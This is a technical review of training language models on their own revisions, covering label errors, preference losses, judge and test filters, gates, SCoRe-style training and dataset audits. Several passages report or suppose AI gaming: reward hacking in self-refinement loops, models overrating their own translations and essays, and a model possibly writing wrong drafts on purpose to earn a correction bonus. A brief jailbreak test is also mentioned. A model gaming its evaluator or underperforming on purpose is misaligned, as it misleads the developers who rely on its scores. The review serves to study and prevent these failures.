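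The researchers told GPT-4-turbo to make each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needed no correction. They then rejected revisions that broke the required format or changed the length too much, which usually meant that GPT-4-turbo had misunderstood the task. This left 29,000 pairs. Neither check compares the quality of the draft and the revision, and the paper and its appendices don't report how often the revision was worse. The researchers could have estimated this with the same GPT-4-turbo judge that labelled Llama's answers.

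### An objective that assumes the winner is good

CLAIR's result depended heavily on the loss function. DPO can make both responses less likely, while the researchers' alternative, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), specifies which way each one should move. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the two versions are

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta s(y_l)\big)$$

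$$L_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

APO-zero makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It suits data in which the chosen responses are better than what the model usually writes.

APO-down suits data in which even the chosen responses are worse than the model's usual answers, and it makes both the chosen and rejected responses less likely. The first term of its loss lowers the probability of the chosen response, while the second raises it and lowers the probability of the rejected response. At the start of training, the two effects on the chosen response cancel, so only the rejected response's probability changes. As the rejected response becomes less likely, the second term weakens, and the chosen response starts to become less likely too.

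On the CLAIR pairs, APO-down lost 1.05 points at its best checkpoint and 5.22 on average, while APO-zero produced the largest gain in the study. On answers from other, mostly weaker models, APO-down did better than APO-zero. Both results fit the theory and suggest that GPT-4-turbo's revisions were mostly better than Llama's usual answers. They don't show how many revisions were worse, because a dataset with a modest share of bad ones could produce the same pattern. APO-zero raises the probability of every chosen response, including any revisions that made an answer worse.

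With DPO, which developers use far more widely, the assumed labels had no advantage. Training on CLAIR data added 0.55 points, while training on the judged Llama answers added 4.00. On the second set of questions, the gains were nearly equal, at 5.05 and 5.20.

Another experiment casts doubt on the size of CLAIR's best gain. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split each pair into two separate examples and trained Llama with a version of APO-zero for single responses. By the published formulas, the paired and single-response versions have the same total loss over a whole dataset, apart from a constant. Yet the best gain fell from 7.65 points to 1.40. The model may learn more when it sees both responses in a pair together, or results may vary a great deal between training runs.

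CLAIR also used a reviser that scored about 17 points higher than Llama on the main test. The experiment therefore supports assumed labels when a much stronger model makes light edits, but it provides little evidence about a model revising its own answers. In the journal version, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues add that the best amount of revision is unknown, and suggest training on versions of the dataset with increasingly heavy edits.

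### Imitating revisions

Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested imitation fairly directly in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 responses by GPT-4o mini, either drafts or revisions. For one set of revisions, GPT-4o mini used a critique of each draft, and for the other, it used feedback on a carefully chosen answer to a similar request. The table shows the trained model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model's responses on two benchmarks.

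| Responses used for training | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 39.0% | 29.8% |
| Revisions after a critique of the draft | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| Revisions guided by a good example | 44.0% | 35.9% |

Models trained on revisions did better than models trained on drafts in every comparison, so imitating revisions seems to have been worthwhile on average. But the gains from the ordinary critique were small. Each AlpacaEval figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could account for much of those gains. The clearer gain on Arena-Hard came when the reviser had a good example to work from.

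Hugging Face's open recipe marks every revision as the preferred answer. Hugging Face tested its finished model on ten provocative prompts, such as a request for ways to steal a neighbour's pet. The table shows how many times each model avoided an undesirable answer. The jailbreak is a prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules.

| Model | No extra prompt | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Jailbreak and safety instruction |
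|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated revisions, then DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Imitated revisions only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Baseline without revisions | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Training on revisions clearly made the model safer on these prompts, but the preference stage added no benefit that the test could detect. In the first two columns, scores were already perfect, so DPO couldn't raise them. In the other two, DPO had room to improve the model but didn't. With only ten prompts, the test would probably miss a small benefit, or slight damage from wrong labels. It also included no ordinary requests, so it couldn't show whether the model had begun refusing requests it should answer.

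Hugging Face checked whether the model was still helpful using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that a GPT-4 judge scores from 1 to 10. Adding 15% of the revision dataset to ordinary chat data raised the score from about 6.25 to 6.38, and adding more raised it further. Hugging Face warns that this probably happened because the reviser, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was already a strong model and passed on some of its general ability through its revisions. Scores varied more after DPO, but Hugging Face found no evidence of a significant loss.

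### Llama 3-8B's endless goodbyes

A similar experiment on a model of almost the same size had worse results. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Xue Zhang, 2025) applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B. The model was first trained to imitate 10,000 of its own revised answers to harmful requests, then trained with DPO on pairs of new answers that GPT-4o had compared. As in the original method, bad revisions could enter the training data only in the imitation step.

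The share of attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss was in the second turn of the conversations, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, compared with a fall from 6.84 to 6.63 in the first turn.

The finished model sometimes failed to end its answers properly. It repeatedly thanked the user, offered more help and wished them a great day. Xue Zhang traced this to the training revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. Training a model to imitate repeated symbols teaches it to continue text by repeating it, and here the repetition apparently spread from emojis to whole sentences.

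This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by removing the emojis and retraining. It also reported no scores for the model between the two stages, so it's unclear how much of the lost helpfulness came from the revisions and how much from DPO.

Xue Zhang suggests that small models can't improve themselves reliably because their output is too poor. But the Hugging Face model had only 7 billion parameters, and its developers reported no such collapse. They mixed the revisions with a large set of helpful conversations and used examples to discourage unwanted phrases. Xue Zhang's description of the imitation stage mentions only revised answers to harmful questions. This difference in training data may have mattered more than the model's size.

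The emojis also show how a revision can make a response worse in a way that its label doesn't cover. A polite refusal followed by twenty smiling faces is still less harmful than instructions for robbing a bank, so a judge comparing only harmlessness would correctly prefer it. But a model that imitates the whole response learns the emojis along with the refusal.

In a follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Xue Zhang had GPT-4o-mini clean the revisions before the imitation stage. It removed emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off endings, but was told not to change a response's meaning or whether it helped or refused. It then cleaned the new answers the same way before GPT-4o compared them, in case some repetition remained after imitation.

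The follow-up reports only training curves. Loss in the imitation stage fell from 2.06 to 1.73, and by the end of DPO the model ranked 67.6% of pairs in the labelled order. These figures show that training ran smoothly and that the model was learning the labels. Finding out whether it stopped repeating itself requires reading or measuring new responses. Xue Zhang had prepared tests of helpfulness, safety and repetition but had not yet run them on the new model, so the cleaning may well have worked but this is unconfirmed.

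### When a model trains on its own corrections

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, June 2026) measured both the damage from revision and the effect of training on the revised outputs. It used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out from people's statements who is which.

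In the RevisionSE method, a model writes an answer, checks it, and revises it for up to four rounds. If the model judges one version incorrect and the next correct, the two become a preference pair, with the later version as the preferred answer. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, the researchers also had each model judge separately written answers without revising them, and trained it on pairs labelled with the true solutions. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles solved. For the method without revision, it shows the best result when the researchers tried several settings.

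| Model | Before training | Own judgements, no revision | RevisionSE | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The 12B model got most of the benefit that true labels could provide, and the 1B model got none. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Qwen2.5-7B gained much less than the smaller Gemma 3 4B. Revision itself contributed little. Gemma 3 4B gained 9.7 points from judging separate answers and only 1.5 more from RevisionSE.

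Qi and colleagues measured how one round of revision affected Gemma 3 4B's answers to 100 training puzzles. Revision made 12 of the 59 initially right answers wrong, a harm rate of 20%, and corrected 27 of the 41 wrong ones, a recovery rate of 66%. If every revision were labeled the better version, 12 of the 39 pairs in which correctness changed would be mislabeled, or 31%.

The paper gives no counts for Gemma 3 1B, but it reports that harmful revisions were nearly as common as helpful ones, especially on harder puzzles. About half of the labels on changed pairs would then be wrong, and under DPO the wrong labels would cancel out the right ones.

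RevisionSE doesn't assume that every revision is better, but the model's own verdicts were a poor check. Given 50 right and 50 wrong answers, Gemma 3 4B judged 55 correctly and Gemma 3 1B judged 51 correctly. If these error rates apply independently to the draft and the revision, keeping only the pairs that the 4B model judged to have improved would reduce the mislabelled share of changed pairs from 31% to about 23%. For the 1B model, the share would fall from 50% to about 48%, assuming that equal numbers of its revisions were harmful and helpful.

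At those rates, DPO's ideal margin in favour of the right answer would be about 1.2 for the 4B model and 0.1 for the 1B model. The estimate is rough, because a model that misjudges a draft may well misjudge the revision in the same way. But it fits the training results: the 4B model gained 11.2 points and the 1B model gained nothing. The 1B model could learn the puzzles, since training on true labels raised its score by 4.7 points.

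The counts also call for caution. In a separate analysis of Gemma 3 4B, most successful corrections took three to five steps, which is hard to reconcile with 27 corrections in a single step. The two analyses may differ in their puzzles or in how steps were counted. The paper gives no counts for the 12B model, whose result would be the most useful to explain.

### The experiment nobody has published

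No published experiment appears to vary the share of harmful revisions in a dataset and retrain a model on each version. The studies above compare different models, revisers and training methods, so they can't show how much damage each additional bad revision does.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest substitute. While a model was being trained with reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model revised its answers. The model learned to imitate a revision only if the revision earned a higher reward than the draft.

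When the researchers let the model imitate all the revisions, including the worse ones, training suffered. They show this only as a curve and don't say how many bad revisions were included, so the damage per bad revision can't be calculated. As the model improved during training, more of the frozen reviser's attempts were worse than the drafts. Late in the coding experiment, revision improved fewer than 10% of the answers.

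This happened even though the coding reviser saw each draft's score and was told to copy a perfect program exactly. A developer who measures the harm rate only before training may therefore underestimate the later rate.

Related experiments varied the quality of the training data. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022), a model trained to correct mathematical answers did better when its training pairs included only corrections that raised the score. *Learning to Check* (2024) varied the mix of right and wrong solutions in training data for self-correction, and warns that too many wrong ones may lead a model to reject right answers. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning left a model 4.4 points below its starting score when researchers replaced 75% of its training answers with wrong ones. Those wrong answers were planted, so they may not follow the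 pattern of errors that revision produces.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple on tasks with known answers. Researchers could sort real revisions into harmful and helpful ones, then train models on equal-sized datasets in which the harmful share ranges from zero to one half. Comparing these models with others trained with the same share of labels reversed at random would show whether real revision errors do more damage than random ones.

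## Filters that check a revision before it is used

The most direct way to guard against harmful revisions is to remove them before training. Some filters run tests or use an answer key, some compare the revision with the draft, and some look only at the draft. All of them also throw away some good revisions.

### Running the tests again

For code, the most direct check is to run the draft's tests on the revision. A strict filter accepts a revision only if it passes every test the draft passed and at least one that the draft failed. If the draft passes eight tests out of ten, the filter accepts a revision that passes all ten. It rejects one that passes nine but fails a test the draft passed, even though its total is higher than the draft's.

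*VERAS* (2026) uses a rule of this kind in a system that writes programs for operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. A new program replaces the current one only if its structure is no less valid and it does no worse on the constraints the system can check. While the current program still breaks constraints, the system accepts partial progress. Once the system moves on to improving performance, it accepts only programs with no detected violations. If a new program fails the check, the system discards it and starts the next attempt from the current one.

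A looser rule keeps more good revisions. *Mi-Memory* (2026) describes a memory system for personal assistants that tests proposed changes to its own settings. The system allows a few previously correct cases to fail, but rejects a change if too many do. Small losses could add up over many accepted changes, so the system also restores its best earlier version if the current one falls too far behind.

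The strict rule does the most harm on hard problems, where it may reject a revision that repairs three functions because it breaks one. It also rejects a correct revision if an old test expects the faulty behaviour. A developer can recover some of these rejected revisions by sending them back for another round with the failing tests attached.

Bad revisions get through wherever the tests have gaps. The tests in SWE-bench Verified missed about 23% of the small changes researchers made to check them. In one experiment described earlier, adding a security scanner as a gate made hidden degradation more common.

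### Checking a known answer

With an answer key, a developer can compare each draft with its revision, mark the revision as chosen if it helped, mark the draft as chosen if the revision did harm, and drop ties. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, this would give 381 pairs that favour the revision and 44 that favour the draft, all correctly labelled by their final answers. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, it would give 122 pairs that favour the revision and 159 that favour the draft.

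The filter loses no helpful corrections, but it would keep only 425 of the smaller model's 1,319 pairs and 281 of the larger model's 3,270. Some of the discarded ties would have been useful, such as a revision that reached the same answer by sounder reasoning.

The check also misses the kind of false steps that Srivatsa and colleagues found, which still lead to the right final answer. Passing the check is especially weak evidence on yes-or-no questions, because any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so even a reviser that switched answers at random would produce "corrections" that pass.

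### What a judge can remove

Without an answer key, developers can ask a judge to compare the draft with the revision and discard the pair if it prefers the draft. Suppose the judge is right with probability $q$, whichever version is better. If a share $m$ of the changed pairs is mislabelled at first, the share after filtering is

$$m' = \frac{m(1-q)}{m(1-q) + (1-m)q}$$

The table applies this to the two Llama models with a judge that is right 80% of the time.

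| | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful revisions kept | 305 of 381 | 98 of 122 |
| Harmful revisions kept | 9 of 44 | 32 of 159 |
| Mislabelled share before | 10.4% | 56.6% |
| Mislabelled share after | 2.8% | 24.6% |

In both cases, filtering with the judge divides the ratio of wrong labels to right ones by four and discards a fifth of the helpful revisions. But the larger model starts with so many wrong labels that a quarter of those left after filtering are wrong. To get that share down to 5%, the judge would have to be right about 96% of the time.

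The developer could instead reverse the label whenever the judge prefers the draft. This keeps every pair, but 20% of the labels would be wrong because the judge is wrong that often. Reversing labels would be better than discarding pairs for the larger model but much worse for the smaller one, whose labels were already 90% correct under the assumption that the revision is always better.

If two judges' errors were independent, requiring both to agree that the revision is better would reduce the larger model's share to 7.5%. It would also discard 36% of the helpful revisions.

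A judge that must pick a winner will choose at random between two equally good answers, so about half of the smaller model's 894 ties would pass the filter and make up 59% of the remaining data. Letting the judge declare a tie would remove many of these ties.

A reward model can also check a revision by scoring both versions, and the developer can require the revision to score higher by a minimum margin. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 1.39 corresponds to an 80% chance that the revision is better. A larger margin removes more ties and harmful revisions but also more small improvements. The reward model must be trained on real comparisons, though, not assumed labels. The developer can also combine the results of several reward models by vote.

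### How often Refine-n-Judge rejects a revision

Cayir and colleagues don't report an overall rejection rate for Refine-n-Judge. Because a chain stops at its first rejected revision, nearly every chain contains exactly one rejection.

Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how often the judge rejected revisions. In one experiment, the chains averaged 3.4 rounds. If only the last round in each chain was rejected, the judge rejected about 29% of revisions. On a dataset of 78,000 prompts, most chains had only one or two revisions. If those counts include only accepted revisions, the judge rejected between a third and a half of the attempts in those chains.

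The researchers also repeated each comparison ten times with the answers in random order. The judge always preferred the first revision to the draft, but its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within four revisions. When it compared the last accepted version with the rejected one, agreement was close to 50%. The final rejection was therefore often a guess, and some rejected revisions were probably as good as the versions the judge kept. Once revisions stop making any difference, a judge that accepts half of them will also accept an average of one unhelpful revision per chain before it stops.

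Judging still helped in long chains. The fifth revision beat the second in 81% of comparisons with the judge, but in only 33% without it. GPT-4 preferred the judged loop's output to the unjudged loop's about half the time after one or two rounds, and up to 72.5% of the time after more. A filter may add little to a loop of only one or two rounds.

Training on the final versions rather than the original answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 34.8% to 37.5%. But Cayir and colleagues did not train a model on unjudged revisions, so the gain may come entirely from the revisions rather than the judging. The Llama model that revised and judged answers in their pipeline also preferred the trained 8B model 69.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% to 64.2% for three other judges, which could mean that the two models have similar preferences.

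### When the judge misses what the reviser missed

The 80% calculation assumes that the judge is equally good at recognising helpful and harmful revisions. If it has the same blind spots as the reviser, it will accept many harmful revisions. The next table keeps the share of helpful revisions the judge accepts at 80% and varies the share of harmful ones it rejects.

| Harmful revisions caught | Mislabelled share, Llama-3.1-8B | Mislabelled share, Llama-3.1-70B |
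|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 44.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 56.6% |
| 0% | 12.6% | 62.0% |

A judge that rejects 20% of revisions regardless of quality makes the labels no better and discards a fifth of the data. It would still be right on 74% of the smaller model's changed pairs, because most of those revisions were helpful. Overall accuracy can therefore make a useless filter look good. The useful measure is how often the judge rejects revisions that are known to be harmful.

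*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) documents a self-judging filter failing in this way. Six models translated text from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo into English, then revised their translations for up to ten rounds. The loop accepted a revision only if the model's own error count gave it a higher score. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 meant no errors.

A human rater found no measurable improvement in the revised translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, yet the models' scores for their own work had moved further from the rater's. GPT-4 overrated its drafts by 8.1 points on average and its tenth versions by 14.6. One source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4's second revision read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 had raised its own score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0,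 while the human score was still −11.

The acceptance rule contributed to this because it keeps revisions whose faults the model fails to detect, as well as those that are better. Each round is another chance to accept a revision with undetected faults. The models also overrated their output more when they chose the best of several separate translations. LLaMA2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.75 points and the one it scored highest out of 32 by 20.9.

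Style seems to be part of the reason models misjudge their revisions. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations, quality fell, but the models rated it higher. Models could make real corrections when a separate tool with access to a reference translation located the errors. With that help, GPT-4 raised the score of the sentence about the mice from −11 to −1 on the human scale.

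A judge's scores can also depend on whether it sees earlier rounds. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times while another instance of GPT-3.5 scored them. The scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the last versions had got worse. When the same model scored each essay without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human readers' scores.

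The gap was also not statistically significant when the writer and the judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds. It was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. These models are old, but a filter should still judge the two versions in a fresh session, without the critique that led to the revision, because this precaution takes almost no extra effort.

Recent work also supports hiding from the judge which version is the revision and what the draft scored, because a judge that knows either is no longer an independent check. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels saying who wrote a text can bias a judge in either direction, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores influence new ones.

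Whether judges favour their own model's text is less settled. A judge may prefer its own model's answer because that answer is better, so recent studies surveyed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) use tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from real differences in quality. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each judge's verdicts on its own model family with other judges' verdicts on that family. Gemma and Llama judges favoured their families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own.

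*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that judges had no detectable preference for their own model's text but shared a preference for model-written text. This shared preference would matter most when a person wrote the draft and a model revised it. *Who Judges Matters* also gives evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. Both findings mean that a judge from another company may have some of the same blind spots.

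Even without favouritism, an accuracy of 80% may be too optimistic for a model judging its own work. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models wrote four answers to a question and then picked the best. In 54 of 56 experiments, the pick was not significantly better than a random choice. The test somewhat understates the models' skill, because the choice makes no difference when all four answers are right or all four are wrong. The strongest models, including GPT-4-turbo, did slightly better than chance on nearly every task.

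### Deciding from the draft alone

A judge evaluates a revision after the model has written it, while a gate decides beforehand whether to ask for one. Using a gate saves computation, but the decision rests on less evidence because there is no revision to examine. The gate has to predict whether revision would help, and doubt about the first answer isn't enough to show that, since the model may still get it wrong however often it tries again.

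Zhang tested such gates in September 2026. For each model and test, a small classifier predicted which drafts were worth revising. It was trained on examples with known answers and used features of the draft such as the model's confidence, the length of the answer and whether the marking program could read it. The table gives accuracy under three policies.

| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
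|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Devstral-2, Corr2Cause | 78.1% | 40.0% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate turned an 8.5-point loss into a 5.2-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B, but eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain for Qwen3-Coder. Zhang also recorded which policy a selection procedure chose for each of the 82 combinations. In 10 of them, the chosen policy did worse than never revising.

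A gate that raises accuracy may still leave many wrong labels. Qwen2.5-7B's gate let through 276 helpful revisions and 106 harmful ones, so 28% of the changed pairs would be mislabelled if the developer marked every revision as chosen. The next table compares the revisions that other gates let through with the full counts given earlier.

| Model and test | Helpful let through | Harmful let through | Mislabelled before | After |
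|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 369 of 381 | 24 of 44 | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 81 of 96 | 17 of 40 | 29.4% | 17.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 191 of 213 | 30 of 49 | 18.7% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 127 of 130 | 43 of 44 | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 138 of 301 | 33 of 50 | 14.2% | 19.3% |

The last gate made the labels worse, because it blocked more than half of the helpful revisions but only a third of the harmful ones. These comparisons are approximate, since Zhang could not confirm that both sets of counts cover the same examples.

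Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't establish that every result came from examples that weren't used to choose the gate's settings. Any gains measured on reused examples are probably too high. Simple thresholds on the draft's format did about as well as the full gates, with median gains of 0.4 and 0.5 points on BoolQ. The two medians cover different models, but some gates may mainly have learned to detect answers that the marking program couldn't parse.

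*CoRefine* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) gives a small neural network the model's confidence at every point in its reasoning. The network then decides whether to stop, check the reasoning or try another approach. Wrong answers began with slightly higher confidence than right ones but ended with lower confidence, so relying on early confidence would be misleading. When the network decided to stop on most of the attempts at a problem, the answer was right 92.6% of the time.

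That figure covers only the cases where the network was confident. In validation, its individual decisions matched the best action 83% to 84% of the time. Always stopping would have matched it about 70% of the time, because about 70% of the answers were already right.

The model can also judge its answer in words before trying again. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) describes a method that writes a new answer from scratch only when a verifier marks the first one wrong. This method had a harm rate of 4.5% and a recovery rate of 38.6%, compared with 14.0% and 8.8% for a method that revised repeatedly. At those rates, the break-even starting accuracy is about 90% for regeneration and 39% for repeated revision.

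### The KEEP rule

In some of Zhang's experiments, the model decided within the revision prompt whether to change its earlier answer. It had to write KEEP by default, or CHANGE and a new answer if it could identify a concrete contradiction.

With Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K, this rule prevented revision from doing any harm or any good. The model wrote KEEP 869 times, and the rule kept the answer by default another 432 times. The remaining 18 cases brought no improvement, so the model had 533 right answers before and after. The rule had allowed almost no revisions, but a developer who saw only the unchanged score might conclude that revision had made no difference.

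The same rule can hide how poorly a model revises. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.9% before revision and 37.1% after revision with the rule. It failed to produce a usable verdict in 664 cases, and when Zhang scored its proposed answers directly, none counted as correct. Much of this was due to formatting errors, but without the rule those outputs would have replaced the drafts.

A strict KEEP rule is a safe filter, but it may leave very little to train on, because drafts kept word for word add nothing to preference training. Llama-3.1-8B wrote CHANGE 731 times under this rule, so the amount of usable data depends heavily on the model.

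### Training the reviser to leave good answers alone

A developer can also train the reviser to make fewer bad revisions instead of filtering them out. SCoRe, from Google DeepMind, was an early success. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of good revisions of mathematical answers. The table gives flips as shares of all problems, and its last column shows how many changed pairs would be mislabeled if the revision were always labeled the winner.

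| Training | Draft accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 15.8% | 4.6% | 77% |
| Successful corrections only | 55.4% | 19.6% | 5.4% | 78% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 46% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 40% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | – |
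| SCoRe | 60.0% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 19% |

The second row shows a risk of using an answer key to choose training data for a reviser. Kumar and colleagues kept only revisions that had turned a wrong answer right. Every example therefore showed the model changing its answer, and after training it spoiled more right answers than before. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right fixed this, though in one case the model stopped correcting anything.

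As training went on, the fine-tuned models also corrected mistakes at a higher rate in a fixed set of drafts from the original model, but at a lower rate in their own new drafts.

SCoRe avoids this by training on the model's current drafts in two stages. The first rewards a correct second answer while holding the first answer close to what the original model would write, so that the model learns to treat the two attempts differently. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for the change between them:

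$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

$r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $\alpha = 2$, for example, fixing a wrong answer earns a total of 3, keeping a right one earns 2, repeating an error earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −1. This could teach a model to write a wrong draft on purpose and then fix it. Draft accuracy rose to 60.0%, so there is no sign that this happened.

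Training reduced the harm rate from 30% to 2.3% and raised the recovery rate from about 10% to 14.5%. But about one in five changed pairs would still have a wrong label, because the model repaired only 5.8% of the problems.

Later methods give the model more practice at finding errors. According to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), S3C-MATH inserts wrong steps into correct solutions and trains the model to detect and fix them. SPOC uses reinforcement learning to make a model alternate between solving and checking. S²R starts with supervised examples of checking and revising, then rewards both the final result and the steps. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that the reinforcement learning in S²R, rather than the supervised examples, makes self-correction usable.

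Abbasloo and Cheng tested whether such training also helps a model deal with bad criticism in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (November 2026). They trained a model to answer a question, argue against its answer in a separate context, judge whether the objection was sound, and then give a final answer. The reward penalises giving up a right answer as much as refusing a valid correction. The objections earn no reward, so the model has no incentive to make them weak.

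The researchers then challenged the models on 327 questions, using counterarguments from 17 sources. After training, Qwen3-8B kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. SCoRe, which they retrained for comparison, did not make the model less likely to abandon right answers.

With the new method, Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer less often when the challenger was right and the model wrong, falling from 84.1% of the time to 53.3%. To check whether the model had only become less likely to change its answers, Abbasloo and Cheng multiplied the odds of a right final answer in this situation by the odds when the model was right and the challenger wrong. A model that switched equally often in both situations would score 1. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 6.0 to 9.1, so it had also become better at telling good objections from bad ones.

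At these rates, the trained model does better than the original only if the draft is right in more than about 46% of the disputes where exactly one side is right. On harder problems, where most drafts are wrong, the original model would produce more right answers because it gives way more readily.

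## Auditing and cleaning a finished dataset

A developer who has marked every revision as chosen can still estimate how many of those labels are wrong by having people compare the draft and the revision in a sample of pairs. This is usually possible because the dataset keeps the drafts as the rejected responses.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, provide a good model for this kind of audit. They drew 160 random pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 169,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies. Three annotators who knew the dataset chose the better response in each pair, or marked both as good or both as bad, and noted their reasons. The majority preferred the response that the dataset marked as rejected in 25% of pairs, and judged both responses bad in another 25%.

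An audit of revision pairs needs some extra precautions:

1. Sort the prompts into groups by difficulty, and draw a random sample from each group.
2. Hide the labels, shuffle the order of the two versions, and remove phrases such as "here is a revised response" from the copies that annotators see. Record those phrases separately as faults.
3. Have at least three people compare each pair without seeing the critique, and let them answer "no difference" or "both bad".
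4. Ask separate questions about accuracy, usefulness, harm and missing content.
5. Restore the labels, and report how often the revision won, lost and tied in each group.

Asking annotators separate questions should reduce disagreement. Yeh and colleagues measured agreement between annotators at only 0.46 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They attributed 37% of the disagreements to annotators judging the same fault more or less severely, 29% to annotators looking for different qualities, and 28% to subjective requests.

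### How many pairs to check

If a share $p$ of $n$ sampled pairs is mislabelled, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 10% of 400 sampled pairs are worse after revision, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. For the 25% that Yeh and colleagues found in 160 pairs, the margin is about 7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. The size of the full dataset hardly affects the margin unless the sample covers a large part of it.

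When an audit finds no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is too optimistic. A better method is to solve $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$, the error rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. The answer is roughly $3/n$, so finding no errors in 300 pairs means the rate is probably below 1%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no errors in a final check of 100 examples from a set of 12,769 mathematics problems. By this rule, the error rate could still be 3%, or about 380 problems.

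Each difficulty group needs a large enough sample of its own. In the earlier example with 1,000 easy prompts and 1,000 hard ones, a random sample of 400 pairs would include about 74 whose correctness had changed, only 16 of them from easy prompts. About nine of those 16 (56%) would have wrong labels, but with a margin of error of 24 points, the audit couldn't establish that wrong labels outnumbered right ones. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require about 1,200 easy pairs.

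*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a smaller audit, with 20 cases from each of three groups. In one group, 19 of the 20 labels were right. In another, about 20% were wrong, partly because the labelling process had mixed up which party's motion a court had granted. If that means four errors in 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 44%, so an audit this small can reveal a serious problem but can't show precisely how common it is.

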